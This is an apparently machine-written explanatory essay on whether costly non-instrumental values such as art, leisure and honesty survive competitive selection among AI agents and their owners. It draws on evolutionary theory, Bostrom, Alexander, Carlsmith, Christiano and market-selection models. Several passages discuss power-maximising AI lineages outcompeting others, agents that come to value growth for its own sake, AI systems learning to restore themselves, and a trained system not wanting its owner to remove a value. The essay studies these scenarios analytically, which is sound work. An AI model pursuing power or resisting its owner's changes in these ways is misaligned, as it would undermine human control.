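# Can non-instrumental values survive competition among AI agents and their owners?

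## What it means for a value to cost something and to be selected against

People spend time and money on things they want for their own sake, such as music, festivals, rest, and keeping their word when lying would earn them more. A rival who skips these has more of both left over. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long asked whether competition gradually eliminates such habits. The question now also applies to AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and to their owners. An owner here is the person, firm or state that deploys an agent, receives its returns and decides whether to keep, change or copy it.

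Suppose two owners run trading agents that are identical except that one spends a tenth of its profit commissioning music that nobody buys. Both agents start with the same capital and earn 10 percent a year. What happens to the agent that commissions music depends on what the owners do as well as on its returns. If its owner compares the two agents' results and replaces it with a copy of the other, the spending on music ends immediately. If both owners let their agents reinvest, it grows at 9 percent a year instead of 10 and commissions more music every year. If both owners withdraw all the remaining profit each year, the two agents stay the same size. An owner who enjoys the music may well make copies of the agent that pays for it.

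### Three ways to pay for a value

A non-instrumental value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates this by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and that is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. Philosophers mostly ask what really is good in this way. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) separates intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has as an end. The question about competition is more modest, because it concerns only what an agent treats as an end, rightly or wrongly.

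For an AI agent, it is enough to define values as systematic preferences, which show in consistent choices. The systems theorist Heylighen (2026) uses this definition in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Heylighen thinks that current AI systems have only "acquired preferences" and no inherent values, because they do not have to keep themselves alive. That may be right, but a trading agent that reliably pays for music has less money as a result, whether its preference is acquired or inherent.

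A value is costly if pursuing it uses resources that a rival without it would use to compete, or rules out profitable actions that the rival would take. Some non-instrumental values cost nothing in a contest for resources. The philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods includes power as well as beauty and friendship, and an agent that wants growth and control of resources for their own sake, a power-maximiser, gets ahead by pursuing them.

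Art and leisure cost whatever the agent spends on them. This spending is easy to find in a budget and easy to trim, since an agent under pressure can halve what it spends on music and still support music.

A refusal to lie costs an agent the profit it would have made by lying. This cost does not appear in a budget, and it is zero as long as lying would not earn more than honesty. It grows with the sums at stake and is hard to reduce, because an agent that lies only about large sums has given up the rule. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a cost of this kind. Copies of one agent face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, one of the two actions brings a reward, and only the copies that took it reproduce. If only the task is ever rewarded, every copy that observes the rule slows the growth of its lineage.

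Now suppose that conduct brings the reward in 20 percent of generations and the task brings it in the rest. A lineage that always does the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded, and one that always keeps the rule dies out the first time the task is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage has 80 percent of its copies do the task and 20 percent keep the rule, even though a single copy following that mixture succeeds only 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a copy that always does the task. Good conduct that is only occasionally rewarded can therefore survive as a habit but not as a strict principle. Strictness is best only when the task action never brings a reward. The 80–20 split assumes that all copies face the same state and that a copy that fails leaves no offspring. Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change when those assumptions are relaxed.

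Following a ritual or taboo means giving something up, such as hours spent in ceremony or food left uneaten. Unlike private tastes, these practices are expected by others, so dropping them can bring losses too. An AI version might be a rule that every agent on an exchange must open the day with a formal declaration that no program reads. The sociologist Max Weber described a category that covers all of these cases. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental and intrinsic value* quotes him on conduct based on a belief that ethical, aesthetic or religious behaviour is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success.

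### What selection needs

Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants are copied more, funded more or kept longer than others. A variant's fitness is the rate at which its share of the population, or of the population's resources, grows.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, refined the third condition to require that the trait be heritable, rather than fitness itself. If tall parents leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to how many offspring that generation leaves. Neither account requires inheritance to be genetic. Lewontin allows for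 cultural inheritance, and Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than random members of the two generations do.

AI agents can easily meet these conditions. They vary in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their fine-tunes (extra rounds of training for some purpose) and their prompts (standing instructions in words). The two trading agents could have identical weights and prompts that differ by one sentence about music. Agents inherit by copying, which can be exact. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), child models start with exactly their parent's beliefs, and mutation then replaces some of them. Agents can also pass on what they have learned and choose among variants of themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these two possibilities with ordinary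 Darwinian inheritance.

Some AI systems spread more than others because they receive more funding and are deployed more widely. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe model lineages that compete for computing power, capital and attention. These lineages multiply through deployment and through distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems evolve by natural selection, but Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology.

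Whether an owner can remove a value without losing a useful skill depends on where in the agent the value is stored. Biologists distinguish the replicator, which passes on its structure through copies, from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the interactor, the whole that interacts with the environment. Weights and prompts are replicators, and the deployed agent, with its tools and its trading account, is the interactor. If the taste for music is a line in the prompt, the owner can delete the line and keep the trading skill. If training has linked the taste to the skill in the weights, an owner who copies the skill also copies the taste. The taste is then a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is linked to another trait.

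The conditions can hold for several kinds of unit at once. An owner can keep or delete a single agent, and the owner's capital can grow or shrink. A firm, which may have many owners, can go bankrupt regardless of what any one of them wants. Clients may hire or drop a group of agents as a team. When groups with a certain norm survive, grow or attract imitators more than other groups do, the norm spreads by cultural group selection.

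Selection at one of these levels can work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle crowds out the normal one inside the organism, but a fungus that contains only the abnormal kind dies. Lying could have a similar effect in a sales firm. If managers copy whichever agent closes the most deals, agents that lie could multiply until customers leave. Protecting a value at one level can also move the disadvantage to the next. An owner who shields the musical agent from replacement grows more slowly than a competing owner who does not. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, makes the same argument about states: one that favours pursuits that use up resources at home will, in the long run, lose ground to those that pursue only output.

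### Why the holder does it, and why it lasts

Selection does not depend on the agent's motive. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick that road.

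The holder's reason for a practice is distinct from its selective function, which is the effect that keeps it in the population. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad. It has that distaste because bitter berries are often poisonous, and animals that disliked them were more likely to survive. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such feelings "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection, making the animal reject the berry before the poison can kill it.

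A ritual could likewise persist because groups that perform it hold together better, even though its performers value it for its own sake. Finding that function would not turn the ritual into a means, since nobody performs it to get that benefit. But if the benefit disappears, selection begins to work against the ritual, however sincerely people perform it.

Selection may be slow. Bostrom describes humans as in "evolutionary disequilibrium". Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, because people mostly want sex and family life and have no great desire for descendants as such. A practice that uses up resources may therefore persist today even though it stopped giving a competitive advantage long ago.

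### Routes to survival

A costly value declines when some rivals lack it, pass that lack on to their successors, and propagate faster than those that hold it. The value can survive if any of these conditions fails.

One is a hidden benefit, which the holder gets without seeking it. The unsold music might show clients that the agent has money to spare, since a struggling agent could not afford to imitate it. The music would then be a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because those without the quality would lose too much by faking it. Bostrom considers whether play and art in general could survive this way and mostly doubts it. Advanced agents could let an auditor inspect them directly, much as lenders rely on bank statements rather than Rolex watches. Costly signals can also be worthless in themselves, as in the Kwakiutl potlatch of the American Northwest, where rival chiefs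 destroyed great wealth in public. The benefit must also give the holder an advantage over its competitors. Lo and Zhao point out that an AI lineage that helps humans to its own detriment gains no such advantage if those humans then support every lineage equally.

Others can enforce a norm by making agents worse off if they break it than if they follow it. If the exchange fines any agent that skips the morning declaration, declaring costs less than skipping. It hardly matters what the norm requires, so enforcement can sustain even an arbitrary norm, one that brings no direct benefit. This leaves open who pays to impose the fines.

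Sometimes the selector likes a value for its own sake, as dog breeders like certain ears. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Human taste has the most influence in breeder scenarios. Lo and Zhao's coevolution model shows how an AI lineage could benefit from being helpful. Helping slows the lineage's growth in ordinary times, but when a shared failure hits many copies at once, humans restore the helpful ones first, which can more than make up for the slower growth over the long run. The advantage disappears if humans judge badly which copies were helpful, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. Judging also takes effort, and when everybody shares the benefits equally, people who skip the effort do better, so a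 preference for helpful AI can put the people who act on it at a disadvantage too.

Selection may also be too weak to matter. In the simulation of model beliefs, a model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its fitness and β sets how closely reproduction follows fitness. If the plain trader has a fitness of 1.0 and the musical one 0.9, each has an even chance at β = 0. The musical agent's chance is still 47.5 percent at β = 1, but falls below 1 percent at β = 50. A low β is one form of slack, meaning spare resources or weak competition that let a less fit variant persist. Alchian's firms have slack whenever their rivals are mediocre, because they only have to beat the competitors that actually exist.

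Where selection is weak, a variant can spread widely by chance, which biologists call drift. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm can also last a long time by luck, so its age is poor evidence that its habits are good for business.

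The remaining route is to limit the competition, for example by taxing or banning rivals that lack the value. Bostrom favours this approach and concludes that only a "singleton" could sustain it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top and no outside rival to undercut it. Preventing rivals that lack the value from ever arising would be simpler, but Bostrom thinks it is too late, since some people are already willing to give up their leisure to get ahead.

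### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", and distinguishes two ways they could lose. Their rivals could gradually obtain all their resources, so that they go extinct. Or they could live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of a growing total. Lewontin gives an example of the second: two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Neither takes food from the other, but the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the mix. The musical trader is in the slower strain's position. If its capital grows 9 percent a year and its rival's grows 10 percent, after a century it holds about 29 percent of their joint capital, down from half, and buys roughly 5,500 times as much music as it did at the start.

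Bostrom would still count that as a disaster, because the faster agents have taken up resources that could have served better purposes. He also doubts that they would respect the slower agents' property forever. But he grants in the same essay that such rivals could do good on balance if they make the total larger.

If the total is fixed, as it may be for customers or for this year's supply of chips, an agent whose share shrinks also ends up with a smaller amount. It also matters whether a value's cost is fixed or proportional to profit, because in Alchian's account the firms that disappear are the ones that make losses. A ritual that costs the same amount every day can push an agent into loss once competition has made profits thin enough, but spending a tenth of profit on music can never do so by itself.

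## The argument that competition removes costly values, and the replies to it

Several writers have argued that what happens to the musical trader would happen, given enough time, to every holder of a costly value. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Resources are scarce, so one agent's growth eventually limits another's.
2. Agents can multiply faster than resources grow.
3. Agents differ in their values, and copies inherit the values of the original.
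4. An agent with a costly value grows more slowly than a rival without it.
5. Nothing shelters the slower agent, such as an enforced rule, a sympathetic owner or a surplus.

If all five hold, agents with costly values make up a smaller share of the population after each round of copying. Fast copying also uses up the surplus that supported those values. Bostrom points out that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries, partly because a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about fifteen years to mature.

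Software has no such limits. Bostrom's example is the upload, a human mind transferred to a computer by scanning the brain in detail. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, the copy would be an adult from the start, and the population might double within days. If it doubled every week, a single upload would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. Settling space would not help for long, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources at a rate that grows roughly with the square of time, while the number of copies grows exponentially. Income per copy would fall until hardly any upload could afford to make another, and an upload with that income would have no profit left to spend on music.

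### Futures without consciousness or leisure

In the first of two scenarios, which Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads start renting abilities they used to have. An upload has little reason to know arithmetic if a specialist module does the accounts better. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. In time, the uploads also hire executive modules to run their personal lives. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom allows that the best modules might depend on each other so closely that something like a human mind survives, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

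The workers in "All-Work-And-No-Fun" may still be conscious, but they have lost the things people do for enjoyment. A taste for jokes, games, dancing and friendship was adaptive in our evolutionary past, but endless drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might maximise fitness in future.

Bostrom wants to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has gone well so far, but he does not predict either outcome. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of progress, so we can infer little about the odds from our own record.

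He also notes that a value can disappear before any selection takes place. A state that expects its leisurely habits to make it fall behind may give them up in advance. The owner of the musical trader might do the same if they heard that a competitor planned to enter the market.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) gave the argument its best-known name. Alexander took Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used the name for the incentives that keep people in situations all of them dislike. In one of the essay's examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and have time to make art. Once the population reaches ten thousand, the island can't feed any more rats. A sect that gives up art to look for food then loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the others do. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that takes it up again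 dies out.

Alexander finds the same pattern among factory owners who would like to pay better wages but would lose their customers to cheaper rivals. One competitor gives up something they value to gain an edge, and the others have to do the same. Once they all have, nobody has an edge, and they do not get back what they gave up.

Why, then, is there still so much art? Alexander lists four restraints, which amount to reasons for doubting that costly values have no shelter:

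- **Spare resources.** When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast without competing, until others arrive and breed. Alexander thinks that humanity is living through such a period.
- **Physical limits.** Slaves who never eat or sleep produce less, so even a master who cares only about profit has to stop somewhere.
- **Customers and voters.** A coffee plantation has to please the people who drink its coffee and the people who pick it.
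- **Coordination.** Laws, guilds and social codes can punish whoever starts the race.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all of them. For instance, a plantation with robots that pick coffee no longer needs to please its workers. Better communication might improve coordination, but he doubts it will improve it enough.

Another of his examples concerns the inheritance of values. Members of Quiverfull, a Christian movement, try to have as many children as possible. They calculate that if they start as 2 percent of the population and have eight children per family while everyone else has two, they will make up half the population within three generations. But they also report that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children would produce only 1.6 adult members on average, and the movement would shrink. A lineage of AI agents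 that multiplies by exact copying need not lose members this way.

Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish. This may answer the example of the factory owners, who have a basis for a deal if each would accept slightly lower profits to see workers treated decently. It is a weaker answer to the example of the rats, because the sect that gave up art only needs to raise more young, whether or not it is selfish.

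### Races that an agreement could stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks that Alexander's essay treats two problems with different remedies as one. The first is a race that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals. In a race to settle space, all the settlers might burn up resources for speed when each would rather go slowly. Each participant therefore has a reason to sign an agreement that ends the race, though reaching one may be very hard. Bostrom worries that people will neglect to pay for the survival of leisurely agents because each contribution makes a negligible difference. This is the same kind of problem, since everyone who cares about those agents' survival could gain from a common fund.

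Carlsmith's harder problem is that good values might lose because of what they require, even if nobody wasted anything. To isolate this problem, he sets aside whether humans can compete as workers and whether AI systems can be made to pursue the values their makers intend. He thinks humans cannot compete as workers in the long run, but this need not put their values at a disadvantage. AI systems could do the work while people decided what it was for, just as parents who value their children can hire a security guard to protect them.

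Whether there is such a disadvantage depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), states it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* as the claim that for any strategy an AI system with other aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence.

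The usual illustration is a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, computers and security, and can acquire them by the same means. They differ only in what they finally do with these resources. On this assumption the musical trader is in no danger, since it can reinvest everything, as its rival does, and buy its music later.

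Wei Dai replied to Christiano that an agent can match its rival's influence and still lose most of the value if delay itself destroys what the agent cares about. Wei Dai also doubted that people would successfully copy a strategy they could not understand, even with help from an AI system, if that system deferred to their mistakes.

Christiano thought that rivals who care more about the distant future would gain only a one-time advantage from people's short-sightedness. Wei Dai replied that one such advantage might be enough for much of the future's potential value to be lost. Christiano did accept the related danger that people might hand their resources to an AI system with other aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

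### Where copying the rival fails

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a power-maximiser that reaches a new galaxy and burns it to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. The paperclip machine would not want to do that, because it would have nothing left to make into paperclips, so it would welcome a treaty against it. The power-maximiser loses nothing it cares about by burning the galaxy. An agent with other values can copy the strategy only by destroying what it hoped to use, and it cannot offer a treaty that the power-maximiser would prefer to burning galaxies.

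How much this matters depends partly on physics. If all sides travel at nearly the same top speed, and whoever arrives first can easily defend a galaxy, using more resources to travel faster gains little. If attack is easier, agents with other values have to devote many of their resources to weapons, while a power-maximiser may enjoy the arms race.

Carlsmith lists other cases that are closer to ordinary business. An agent that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a rival whose success depends on lying and stealing. The harm a strategy does can also be a reason not to copy it. If exploitation or tyranny turned out to be the most efficient way to run an economy, people who adopted it to protect their values would bring about what they were trying to prevent. The success of liberal societies is some evidence that neither is the most efficient, but Carlsmith notes that this evidence covers only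 about a century and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

Agents that look after frail humans have to defend them, a burden their rivals don't have. Agents that care what their successors will value have to spend resources on checks that other agents can skip. Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others, whatever their merits. And an agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering can move faster than one that does, even if the answer would have horrified it.

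These disadvantages depend on the rival. A paperclip machine that also refused to lie would gain no advantage from an honest utilitarian's honesty. Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can pick the most dangerous competitor from all possible value systems, and real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land.

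Still, Carlsmith sees a steady pull towards power-maximising. An agent that comes to want money or growth for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else, will tend to gather more of both. Selection could then gradually turn means into ends, without anyone intending to build a power-maximiser. An agreement with the finished power-maximiser would not help, so he turns to restricting which agents can arise or grow, though the dangers of doing that also frighten him.

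### How bleak the winners' world would be

Carlsmith came to regret calling power-maximisers "locusts", because the word suggests mindless pests. A successful power-maximiser would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent opponents, and it would keep learning. If any agent that models itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, a world of power-maximisers would contain a great deal of consciousness. This would also be a reply to Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, but nobody knows whether such modelling is enough for consciousness.

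Carlsmith is less hopeful about the rest. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but the connection is looser. He doubts the view that beauty is just good function, since missiles and factories are not especially beautiful. Cooperation is often useful, but its usefulness gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. A world shaped by competition might at least be varied, with strategies that keep changing, unlike a uniform universe of paperclips. It might also contain constant war and a lot of suffering. He compares it to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He considers a terrible outcome likely enough that nobody should simply let the competition run.

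### What harsh competition has already produced

In a keynote in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether competition has the effect Alexander describes. Humans evolved under severe competition for scarce resources, yet they value friendship, play and justice. If the theory implies that such creatures could not have evolved, something in the theory is wrong.

Millidge argues that competition rewards cooperation. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, but it has to stop its members from cheating. On this account, affection makes people help those who will later help them, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy keeps any one member from becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore and learn. Societies then turn these drives into teachable ideas such as duty, honour and charity.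 Millidge thinks that liberalism spread partly because it let people who disagreed work together, and that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

AI agents might cooperate even more readily, because they could share their internal states directly, remember past behavior for longer, and inspect each other for signs of deceit. Millidge expects values like ours to emerge only under certain conditions, including that agents have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, and cannot work out the best move from scratch each time.

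If he is right, many values that seem to slow growth bring benefits that make up for the resources they use, so the premise that they slow growth is false. The explanation fits honesty and loyalty towards partners best. It applies less well to caring for those who can never return a favour, or to music that doesn't affect how the group works together.

Millidge also argues that competition need not make everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, and improving any one ability brings diminishing returns. Each species also creates openings for others that feed on it or live alongside it. When one type becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

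The musical trader can survive if the plain trader follows a popular strategy whose return falls as more capital goes into it. Suppose the popular strategy earns 11 − 4*p* percent a year, where *p* is that strategy's share of all the capital. The musical trader follows a different strategy that always earns 10 percent, and spends a tenth of that on music, so it grows at 9 percent. When *p* is one half, both traders grow at 9 percent and can coexist indefinitely.

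If a third agent uses the musical trader's strategy but buys no music, it grows at 10 percent and eventually holds three quarters of the capital. The popular strategy holds the remaining quarter, and the musical trader's share approaches zero. Frequency-dependent selection preserves both trading strategies but not the spending on music. This mechanism protects a costly value only if rivals cannot copy the holder's strategy without also adopting the value.

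### Friendship and the habit of cooperating

Commenters on the published talk pressed Millidge on what kind of cooperation would survive. One thought that evolution could have given a social, tool-using animal drives as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Others doubted that machines which trusted each other would also trust people. One of them observed that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world of only corporations would be dead. Human cooperation also developed among beings of roughly similar power, and people's treatment of other species is not encouraging.

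The most probing of these comments distinguishes caring about a friend from having learned that friendly behaviour is useful. People drop learned habits easily, and doing so takes no unusual intelligence. A child who asks its parents for lifts stops when it no longer needs them. Someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for five years may quickly switch to another, and anyone who puts on high heels soon learns a new way to walk. The commenter therefore expects agents that cooperate out of habit to betray their allies once betrayal benefits them, only slightly later than agents that calculate every time. The commenter considers innate drives far more robust and sees real friendship as one of them.

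This is central to the dispute, because friendship is a costly value only when it stops benefiting the agent that holds it. A trader that keeps its promises because customers return will behave just like one that cares about honesty, until it meets a customer who will never return. Millidge's mechanism explains why the behaviour spreads among agents that do get something back. It also suggests why humans acquired the feeling as well as the behaviour. Working out when to help and when to cheat takes more computation than people can manage, so they rely on simple rules such as "thou shalt not steal" instead. Millidge accepts that AI agents able to do the calculation might cooperate without having values in the philosophers' sense.

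The commenter does not show that every AI system's cooperation is a disposable habit. Training could in principle give a system a lasting concern for its partners, as evolution did for humans. The system might then not want to lose that concern, even where it put the system at a disadvantage, but its owner might want it removed.

In reply to the comments, Millidge conceded that competition does not always produce goodness, though it can, and did in human evolution. He still thinks that many competitive processes may lead to cooperation, but accepts that this cooperation need not include humans or resemble what people now consider good. This position is much weaker than a prediction that human values will survive, but it does refute the claim that competition must remove everything except the pursuit of power.

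### When selection is too weak

Slack lets the musical trader carry on, but Millidge argues that it does not protect costly values in general. Most random changes to something that works make it worse, so a population under weak selection tends to drift towards traits that are unfit and strange, and that its members may not like.

The economist Robin Hanson has a similar worry about whole cultures. In the past there were many small societies, and those with damaging customs often died out or copied their neighbours. Today's cultures are fewer, richer and more peaceful, and they change their norms quickly. Hanson fears they can drift far into values that harm them before anything corrects the drift. Low birth rates are his leading example.

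At the other extreme, Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control. At the time of the study he draws on, Hutterite women had nine children on average. If groups like this kept their children in the group and everyone else's fertility stayed below replacement, the relaxed majority would eventually become a minority. Hanson's worry therefore gives a reason to think that slack protects art and leisure only temporarily, because a culture free to keep its harmless luxuries is also free to acquire habits that end it. It does not show that strong competition is good for art or leisure.

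However, drift can be harmful either because it reduces biological fitness or because it makes a society's values worse. A custom that lowers the birth rate is biologically maladaptive, but the society's members may still be right to prefer it. One of Millidge's commenters argued that no natural force, including competition and slack, systematically produces goodness. On that view, even strong selection for a value doesn't show that the value deserves to survive.

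### Which premises are empirical

Scarcity is close to certain in the very long run, because the speed of light limits how fast agents can reach new resources. Over the next few years, it depends on conditions in particular markets, such as how quickly the supply of chips grows compared with the demand for running agents. Software already copies fast, but every running copy needs hardware, so how fast agents multiply depends on the same market conditions and on whether their owners want more of them.

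It is also unclear how much agents' values will vary. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable, but he expects new values to appear anyway as agents learn, mature and combine with one another. Selection would have less variation to act on if there were fewer developers, or if developers all trained for the same conduct. The argument holds only if at least one viable competitor that lacks the value actually exists.

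A costly value requires its holder to give something up, but it slows the holder's growth only if the losses outweigh any gains it brings. Honesty may bring in more customers than it loses, and the taste for music may be a correlated trait, tied to a useful skill. Testing the premise that costly values slow growth therefore requires comparing agents that have the value with otherwise similar agents that lack it, in the market where they compete.

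Whether anything protects the value from competition depends on owners, customers and laws as well as on the agents. The timescale also matters most here. The protection has to last only as long as the people who rely on it need it, and a growth disadvantage of one percentage point a year takes about seventy years to halve the ratio of the slower agent's capital to its rival's. If agents could multiply weekly and fell one percent behind their rivals each generation, the same halving would take about sixteen months.

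## Models of competition between single agents and between owners

The standard model of how shares change under selection is the replicator equation. Suppose variant *i* makes up a share *xᵢ* of a population and grows at the rate *fᵢ*. Then

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the average growth rate, with each variant counted in proportion to its share. A variant gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. If everyone's growth rate rises by five points, no share changes, because the average rises by five points too.

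With only two variants, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂). The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is small when either variant is rare, so a value that almost everyone holds can look safe long after its share has started to fall. Suppose that owners who pay for music hold 99 percent of all capital, and that this spending lowers their annual growth rate by one percentage point. Their share falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year, but by a quarter of a point a year once it has dropped to 50 percent.

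One of the two trading agents grows at 10 percent a year, and the other spends a tenth of its return on music and grows at 9 percent. The ratio of the second agent's capital to the first's is multiplied by 1.09/1.10 each year, so it halves in about 76 years. If both earned 100 percent a year, the second would grow at 90 percent, the yearly factor would be 1.90/2.00, and the ratio would halve in about 13.5 years. With continuous reinvestment, an agent that spends a tenth of its return halves in size relative to its rival for every ten times the rival doubles. The loss therefore comes sooner in a faster-growing economy, even though music takes the same fraction of the return.

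### Spending later

Now suppose the second owner tells the agent to reinvest everything for fifty years and buy music after that. Both agents then grow at 10 percent a year, so there is no gap between them, and each dollar of starting capital becomes $117. An agent that bought music all along would have $74 by then and would have spent about $8 on music. The agent that waited can spend $43 on music in year fifty, about five times as much, and still have $74 left.

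But its rival has $117 at that point. If they are still competing, the patient agent has only delayed its disadvantage. Waiting works fully only if falling behind eventually stops mattering, for example because of a treaty or because nothing is left to compete for. An agent that values music equally whenever it is played has a further problem. Waiting one more year always buys 10 percent more music, so the agent never prefers to spend, and its behaviour looks exactly like a power-maximiser's.

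The plan also needs secure property, because for fifty years the agent holds wealth that a government could tax or a stronger rival could seize. It needs stable values too, because the agent, its successors and its owner must all still want the music after fifty years of reinvesting. Carlsmith's worry that means turn into ends applies strongly here, since reinvesting could become the goal. A new owner could also buy the agent in year forty and cancel the concert.

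Some values cannot be postponed. An agent that lies for fifty years so that it can be honest later has still been dishonest for those fifty years, and money saved for the frail does not help those who die before it is spent.

### Markets that select investors

Economists have studied a similar contest to find out whether markets weed out irrational investors. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarise a result they published in 1992. Each trader in their model has one rule for how much wealth to save and another for dividing the savings among assets. The market favours the rules that make a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest on average. The winner saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and divides the savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. Dividing savings this way is called the Kelly rule, after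 John Kelly, who worked it out in 1956 for repeated bets. If one trader's rules produce faster growth than everyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. Rational traders whose preferences lead them to other rules can lose to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

In this model, music is just one kind of consumption. An owner who spends a tenth of the return on music falls behind at the same rate as one who spends a tenth on a yacht. The musical trader in the earlier example fell behind because its rival's owner spent nothing. Most real owners want returns so they can spend them, so a taste for music is a disadvantage only against owners who spend less overall.

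Even owners who care only about money are not the most likely to survive. Blume and Easley describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) on firms whose owners decide each year how much of the earnings to withdraw. Owners who maximise the expected value of their dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it.

Later work replaced fixed rules with traders who plan ahead. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index:

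*sᵢ* = log *βᵢ* − Σ *ρ* log(*ρ*/*ρᵢ*).

Here *βᵢ* is the trader's discount factor, a measure of patience. At 0.95, consumption next year counts for 95 percent as much as consumption now. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where *ρ* is the true probability of each outcome and *ρᵢ* is the probability the trader assigns to it. This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy, is zero when the trader's beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption goes to zero.

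Suppose two outcomes are equally likely every year. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of about −0.051. Another has a discount factor of 0.98 but wrongly thinks the first outcome has a 60 percent chance, an error that lowers the trader's index by 0.020, to about −0.041. The more patient trader still has the higher index and so drives out the accurate one.

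The index does not include what a trader wants to consume. The value a trader places on one more unit of consumption in some future year is the product of a constant, the trader's discount factor compounded up to that year, the probability the trader gave to the events that led there, and the satisfaction the extra unit would bring. Traders exchange goods until these products are equal. Patience and accuracy compound every year, so a trader with a lower index falls exponentially behind on those two terms. The products can then stay equal only if that trader's satisfaction from an extra unit grows without limit, which happens only as the trader's consumption approaches zero. The trader's tastes affect how consumption declines but cannot stop the decline. The model also has only one good, and it makes no difference whether a trader turns that good into concerts or paperclips. *If You're so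 Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves more generally that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives under any efficient allocation of consumption.

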